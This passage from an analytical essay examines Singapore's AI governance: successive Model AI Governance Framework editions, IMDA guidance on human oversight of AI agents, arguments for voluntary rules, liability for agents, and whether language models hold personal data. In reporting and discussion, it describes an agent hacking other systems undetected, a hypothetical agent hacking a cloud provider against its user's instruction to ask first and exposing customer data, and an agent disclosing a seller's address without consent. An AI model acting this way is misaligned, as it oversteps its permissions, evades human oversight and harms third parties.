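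One of the group's objections concerned human review. In the first edition, the PDPC considered it reasonable to offer customers a human review of important decisions that were fully automated. If a person had already confirmed the AI's recommendation, however, it regarded the decision as no different from one made without AI. The group replied that the AI may have shaped the options the person saw. It also pointed to a 2018 crash involving an Uber test car as evidence that people become complacent when they supervise machines. The second edition drops the exemption. Under the first, the assessor's approval would have been a reason to refuse the injured traveller a further review.

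The group also found the first edition's only full case study unconvincing. UCARE.AI, which estimated patients' bills for four hospitals, said automation made human bias less likely and would effectively remove discrimination by income. The Working Group answered that the first claim could be made about almost any automated system, and that the company had not justified the second. The study also left out who was responsible for the AI and how patients could complain. The PDPC replaced it with the compendium and the eight shorter examples, which are more specific but still describe companies' practices favourably.

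The group wanted guidance on off-the-shelf products, since many companies buy AI as a service. The PDPC met this request in part by adding a list of what to ask suppliers, including how they trained the model and guarded against bias. It continued to exclude from the framework companies that merely update ordinary software that now contains AI.

Other criticisms had little effect. The definition of "human-centric" stayed the same, although the group called the term "extremely vague" and said that a system could understand smokers' preferences very well and use them to advertise cigarettes. The group suggested asking what a well-intentioned company might build that was *not* human-centric.

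The group also wanted the advice on human oversight to cover AI that produces text, images or translations, and asked for a discussion of harms such as stereotyping. The second edition's foreword mentions GPT-2, an early text generator, but the advice on human involvement is still about decisions. A separate framework for generative AI followed in 2024.

The PDPC thanked the Working Group in the second edition. But dozens of companies and other organisations also gave feedback, so the changes the group had asked for may not have been due to it alone.

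### From single decisions to AI agents

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out with software tools, so one instruction can lead to many actions. In January 2026 IMDA published separate guidance for companies that use agents, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It describes four levels of human involvement:

- The agent proposes, and a person directs and approves every step.
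- The agent and the person work together. The agent needs approval for significant steps, and the person can step in at any time.
- The agent works alone but needs approval at critical steps or when something fails.
- The agent works without approval, and a person observes or checks its actions afterwards.

The 2019 and 2020 editions helped a company choose how closely a person should be involved in a type of decision. For agents, the company first limits the tools and systems the agent can use, then decides which actions need approval. IMDA's examples are deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount. Whether an action is reversible was a footnote to the 2020 matrix and is now one of the main considerations.

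IMDA accepted that people can't continuously oversee every agent once a company uses them at scale. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too readily, and told companies to audit regularly whether their human oversight still works. In 2019, the Working Group had raised much the same concern about complacency.

A travel insurer would have to choose carefully which decisions need a person's approval. If an AI agent handled claims and needed permission only for large payments, an assessor would catch large payments made in error but miss wrongful refusals. To protect injured travellers, the insurer would need a person to approve refusals too.

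Roy Ka-Wei Lee, an academic, and Brian Lim, who runs an AI company, argued in *A 'human in the loop' isn't enough* (The Straits Times, 2026) that human approval can become a formality. An employee may be able to review 10 decisions a day properly but not 10,000, and someone who receives hundreds of requests will eventually approve them without thinking. Lee and Lim acknowledged that IMDA had recognised the problem.

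They proposed that people should oversee the system as a whole. Nobody can approve every turn of a driverless car, but people can decide where it may drive, test it and plan for failures. They also wanted ways to detect when an AI crosses its limits and to stop it, since approval points are little use against an agent that bypasses them. As a warning, they cited an OpenAI agent that, according to a July 2026 Reuters report, had hacked other systems for days before company officials noticed.

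At the insurer, this could mean watching for an unusual rise in refusals, taking the agent offline and having assessors reopen its recent cases. Such monitoring is good at finding patterns but could miss one wrongly refused traveller, so the insurer would also need a way for individuals to ask for a review.

IMDA's testing guide for agents, released in October 2026, recommends examining what an agent does throughout a task as well as the final result. Ng gave the example, reported by AsiaOne, of an agent handling an online sale that gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A test that checked only whether the sale went through could have missed this. The same month, Tan Kiat How, the former PDPC Commissioner and now Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, said the government was reviewing and strengthening its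 frameworks for increasingly autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

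## Why Singapore relied on voluntary guidance and existing law

In an interview with the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung (KAS), a German political foundation, Yeong gave his reasons for keeping AI guidance voluntary. The interview is undated but probably dates from 2020, since he treats 2019 as past and mentions an OECD expert network founded "early this year". After leaving government, he returned to the subject in a Straits Times commentary, *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation* (2024), published less than four weeks after the European Union's AI Act came into force. He classed the Act as an overarching AI law, meaning one statute for all sectors. Singapore had no such law in 2020, and in 2024 he reported that Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, had no immediate plans for one.

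### The case against an early law

Yeong told KAS that companies had too little experience with AI for best practices to have formed, and that governance therefore had to be "voluntary and light-touch for now". If a legislature writes detailed duties before anyone knows which precautions work, it may impose the wrong ones.

This argument for waiting should weaken as companies gain experience, but Yeong gave no test for when they would have enough. Generative AI and then AI agents arrived within a few years of the Model Framework, and companies were inexperienced with each of them too. If the argument applies again to every new kind of AI, it could postpone a law indefinitely.

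He also argued that "premature regulation" would make compliance more expensive and so discourage companies from trying uses of AI that were still in their infancy. He offered no figures, and calling regulation "premature" assumes part of the answer, since nobody favours rules that come too early. Yeong said in the same interview that trust is key to adoption. Binding rules may create trust that voluntary ones cannot, and Teo has since moved towards this view. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports her saying that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, in which layers of safeguards give people the confidence to use the technology.

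Yeong next argued that harm depends on how a company uses AI. An online shop might use an object-recognition model to search for merchandise, where a mistake brings up the wrong product. If a driverless car uses the same model to recognise road signs and people, a mistake could kill someone. Yeong expected the rules for such cars to cover the whole system of detection and response, including braking. A rule about the model alone would burden the shop needlessly and would not address a car that recognises pedestrians but brakes too late. He concluded that rules should "ideally be sector specific".

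Yeong's example supports regulating uses of AI, but an overarching law can do that too. Yeong described the EU's Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose. His example also involves a model with one narrow skill. A general-purpose agent might book a restaurant and then make a payment, and a flaw in its underlying model could cause problems in many sectors at once. No sectoral regulator would clearly be responsible for fixing that flaw.

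Finally, Yeong thought existing law already covered many harms. He told KAS that the PDPA and the rules for driverless-car trials applied to AI, and that product liability or tort, the law of civil wrongs, might settle who was to blame within a supply chain. In 2024 he added that the misinformation laws covered deepfakes and that the updated Penal Code could deal with sextortion using them. Parliament could amend laws that fell short, and Singapore was "ready to introduce new laws if necessary". This approach is easier when laws don't depend on a particular technology. In CNA's *Singapore laws must keep pace with technologies yet to be invented* (2026), the law minister, Edwin Tong, cited the fake news and cybercrime laws as examples of laws written to cover more than today's technology.

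The commentary claims "equal emphasis" on adoption and consumer protection, but Yeong's examples lean towards adoption. Parliament changed the law to help developers. The Copyright Act 2021 lets them train models on copyrighted material to which they have lawful access, and amendments to the PDPA let companies reuse personal data for research and business improvement. To protect consumers, agencies mostly explained how existing law applied to AI, although the Penal Code changes protect victims and the health regulator added requirements for AI medical devices.

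### A reasonable standard of conduct

In his December 2019 speech at Singapore Management University, Yeong called voluntary guidance a "strawman to start the conversation", which could lead to later policy. He hoped the frameworks would help establish a "reasonable standard of conduct", which resembles the test that judges apply in negligence cases, though he didn't mention courts.

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. When a technology is new, a judge may have few earlier cases to show what reasonable care involves. Published guidance can help by showing that a precaution was known and practicable.

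If a company's safety-critical AI system injured someone and nobody could override it, the victim could cite the Model Framework's advice that a person should be able to take control, and ask why the company ignored it. A company that had followed the advice could cite it in its own defence. The court would not have to accept either argument, and the victim would still have to prove the rest of the case. The softer wording of the 2020 edition made the framework less useful to such a victim.

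The standard was still unsettled in 2026. IMDA had convened a working group of more than 20 people from law firms, universities, government and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta, with Denise Wong as one of three co-chairs. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), which summarises the group's discussions, lists precautions that each party might reasonably take, such as testing an agent's tendency to take unsafe actions. But the group found it difficult to say what level of safeguards was "reasonable", especially for agents designed to work with little supervision.

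### The assumption that AI is a tool

Yeong wrote in 2024 that Singapore's approach rested on "the assumption that AI is merely a tool". Yet in 2020 he had told KAS that AI differed from earlier technologies because it could learn and "make choices and decisions autonomously". He said that without boundaries it might make decisions that conflict with society's moral and policy standards. He proposed then that companies assess the risks of each use.

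Both statements can be true, because in law a machine can make choices and still be a tool, as long as a person answers for what it does. The 2024 sentence also describes the assumption without defending it. It is harder to say whether a court can still find someone responsible when the machine does something nobody asked for or expected.

Most of IMDA's working group thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases. When an agent follows its instructions, a court can "look through" the agent to whoever gave the instructions. Singapore's courts have already dealt with a simpler version of the problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where a technical fault led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the trades. It decided whether the party that benefited had known of the mistake by looking at what that party's programmer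 knew when writing the program. This test works for software that follows fixed rules, but an AI agent may make choices its programmer never considered.

The group tested the law on a hypothetical case in which Alice tells her AI agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask before taking any high-impact action, but she is asleep and the class may fill up, so the agent hacks the cloud company's servers. This causes further downtime, and the agent accidentally exposes other customers' data to identity thieves. The group thought that everyone involved might have taken reasonable care, in which case nobody would be liable in negligence and the victims would bear their own losses.

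Some members thought the law could handle surprises like this, because liability generally depends on whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial losses even if it can't foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts. Others argued that anyone who builds or uses an agent accepts the risk, since agents are known to be unpredictable. But the group recognised that more capable agents might cause types of harm that nobody could have foreseen.

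The members also disagreed about how hard it would be to prove fault. A victim might have to show whether the model, the software around it or the user's instructions caused the harm, while companies hold much of the evidence. Some members thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint the fault. The paper refers readers to a book by one member, Hannah Yee-Fen Lim of Nanyang Technological University, for more on this. Others replied that courts often deal with shared blame and missing evidence, and could adapt the law case by case. The sceptics have the better argument for consumers, because courts can adapt the law only when someone can afford to sue.

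Strict liability would make a company pay without proof of fault. Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and don't cover losses caused by AI. The EU's new rules will cover defective AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Supporters in the working group thought strict liability would compensate victims more effectively. Opponents worried about unlimited claims, and about treating careful companies the same as careless ones. Possible compromises included capping damages or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses.

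The paper recommends no policy, and Parliament could make any of these changes without passing an overarching AI law. It is therefore largely compatible with Yeong's preference for amending existing law. It poses a stronger challenge to the assumption that AI is merely a tool, because in cases like Alice's there may be nobody who can be held legally responsible.

### Still no overarching law

Singapore appears to have had no overarching AI law as of early November 2026. In October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering stronger measures as systems became more autonomous. On 4 November, Jasmin Lau, Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, told Parliament that the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for AI agents, according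 to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). A focus on high-risk uses would fit Yeong's view that regulation should depend on AI's effects on consumers and the market.

The government continues to issue voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it encouraged companies to publish a plain-language information card for each public chatbot, which Teo compared to a medicine label. Chng (2026) reports in *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* that Google, Meta and several large Singaporean companies agreed to introduce the cards within 12 months.

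### Does a language model hold personal data?

In the 2025 paper *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models*, Yeong applied the PDPA to a technology that was not in general use when Parliament passed the Act. He asked whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, still holds personal data after training. If it does, a company may have to correct errors inside the model, which is much harder than correcting a customer database.

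Training starts by dividing text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and giving each one a number. "Edward" might become "ed" and "ward", which the model can reuse in "edit" and "forward". The list of tokens is the only part of the model that contains readable text.

The model then develops an embedding for each token, a row of numbers that reflects how the token relates to others in the training text. In GPT-Legal, the model Yeong uses as an illustration, each of the 128,256 tokens has a row of 4,096 numbers. Training also adjusts the connections within the model's neural network. The model uses the embeddings and these connections to calculate which token is likely to come next. For example, it rates "mind" or "turn" as more likely than "step" after "re".

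Yeong defined personal data as a collection of facts about someone identifiable. A customer database keeps those facts together in a record, but a list of tokens does not. "Coleman" could be part of the name of Coleman Wong, a Hong Kong tennis player, or of Coleman Street in Singapore, and nothing in the list connects the word to either. Yeong concluded that what the trained model stores "loses the quality of personal data". He accepted that training itself processes personal data, so a developer needs a legal basis for it.

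The Coleman example doesn't prove much, because it concerns the list of tokens, where nobody would expect to find a person's details. Any links between facts would be in the embeddings and the network, which Yeong said contain patterns of words that typically appear together. A strong enough pattern connecting a name with an address can reveal where someone lives.

### Memorisation

Yeong gave an example of such a pattern. ChatGPT can say without searching the web that Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, lived at 38 Oxley Road. The name and address appeared together so often in its training data that the model learned to predict one from the other. This tendency to reproduce frequently repeated material is called memorisation.

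Yeong replied that the model predicts the address rather than retrieving it from a record, and that such answers are often paraphrased, incomplete or wrong. But the difference matters little to a person whose address the model reveals, and Yeong's definition of personal data doesn't depend on how a system stores it. The example is also hard to reconcile with his claim that models don't learn associations between facts during training. And the output may not always be a paraphrase, since in a lawsuit he mentions, the New York Times alleges that ChatGPT reproduces its articles almost word for word.

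He still expected developers to protect personal data. He wrote that revealing a famous person's address might be acceptable, but revealing a private individual's was not. He recommended that developers remove or disguise personal data before training, or add random noise to obscure it. They might also use machine unlearning, an experimental technique for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

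Most companies that deploy a model can't alter it, so Yeong advised them to filter both prompts and responses, and to keep any personal data they need in a conventional database that the AI system can consult. People should still check the results, because the model may get job titles wrong in a CV even when the user supplies the facts.

### The European test and the PDPC's guidelines

The European Data Protection Board, which issues opinions on EU data protection law, had taken a different approach in December 2024. It concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and that people can sometimes extract it (EDPB, 2024). Regulators must therefore judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining anyone's personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators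 must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, so a public model may need more testing than one only employees can reach.

This test deals with memorisation better than Yeong's because it covers what people can extract from a model as well as how the model stores information. It is also more demanding for developers. The EDPB acknowledged that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

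The editor of Yeong's essay added that his conclusion should be read primarily in the context of Singapore's PDPA. That reduces the legal conflict with the EDPB but not the factual disagreement, because what a model has learned does not depend on which country's law applies. Yeong also cited both the Singaporean and British definitions of personal data to support his own.

The PDPC's 2026 guidelines on generative AI apply the same Act as Yeong's essay but seem closer to the EDPB's view of the facts. Chng reports that the commission wanted companies to tell people about AI training partly because sensitive data such as health records could be "exposed or reconstructed" from a model. In its draft, summarised in Drew Network Asia's *Singapore* (2026), the commission noted that models hold training data as embeddings and not in a traditional repository. Yeong had used much the same fact to argue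 that the model did not hold personal data, whereas the PDPC treated it as a practical obstacle for people who wanted to see or correct their data.

According to Rahmat Lim's *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), people keep those rights after a company has used their data to develop a model, subject to the Act's exceptions. The PDPC encourages companies to remove inaccurate personal data from training datasets before future training. It also expects them to adopt suitable techniques for removing such data from models as those techniques mature, and suggests output filters until then. This advice makes most sense if a model can hold personal data, though neither law firm's summary reports an explicit ruling on this.

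The guidelines carry more legal weight than the Model Framework. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes them as advisory but notes that they interpret binding duties under the PDPA, so a company that ignores them risks breaking the law.

However, Yeong thought developers should avoid using personal data to train language models where they could, which is more than the PDPC requires. The PDPC encourages them to anonymise data but lets them collect personal data from openly accessible websites without consent. Its draft also treated large forums that anyone can join as publicly available, even if users must register to read them.
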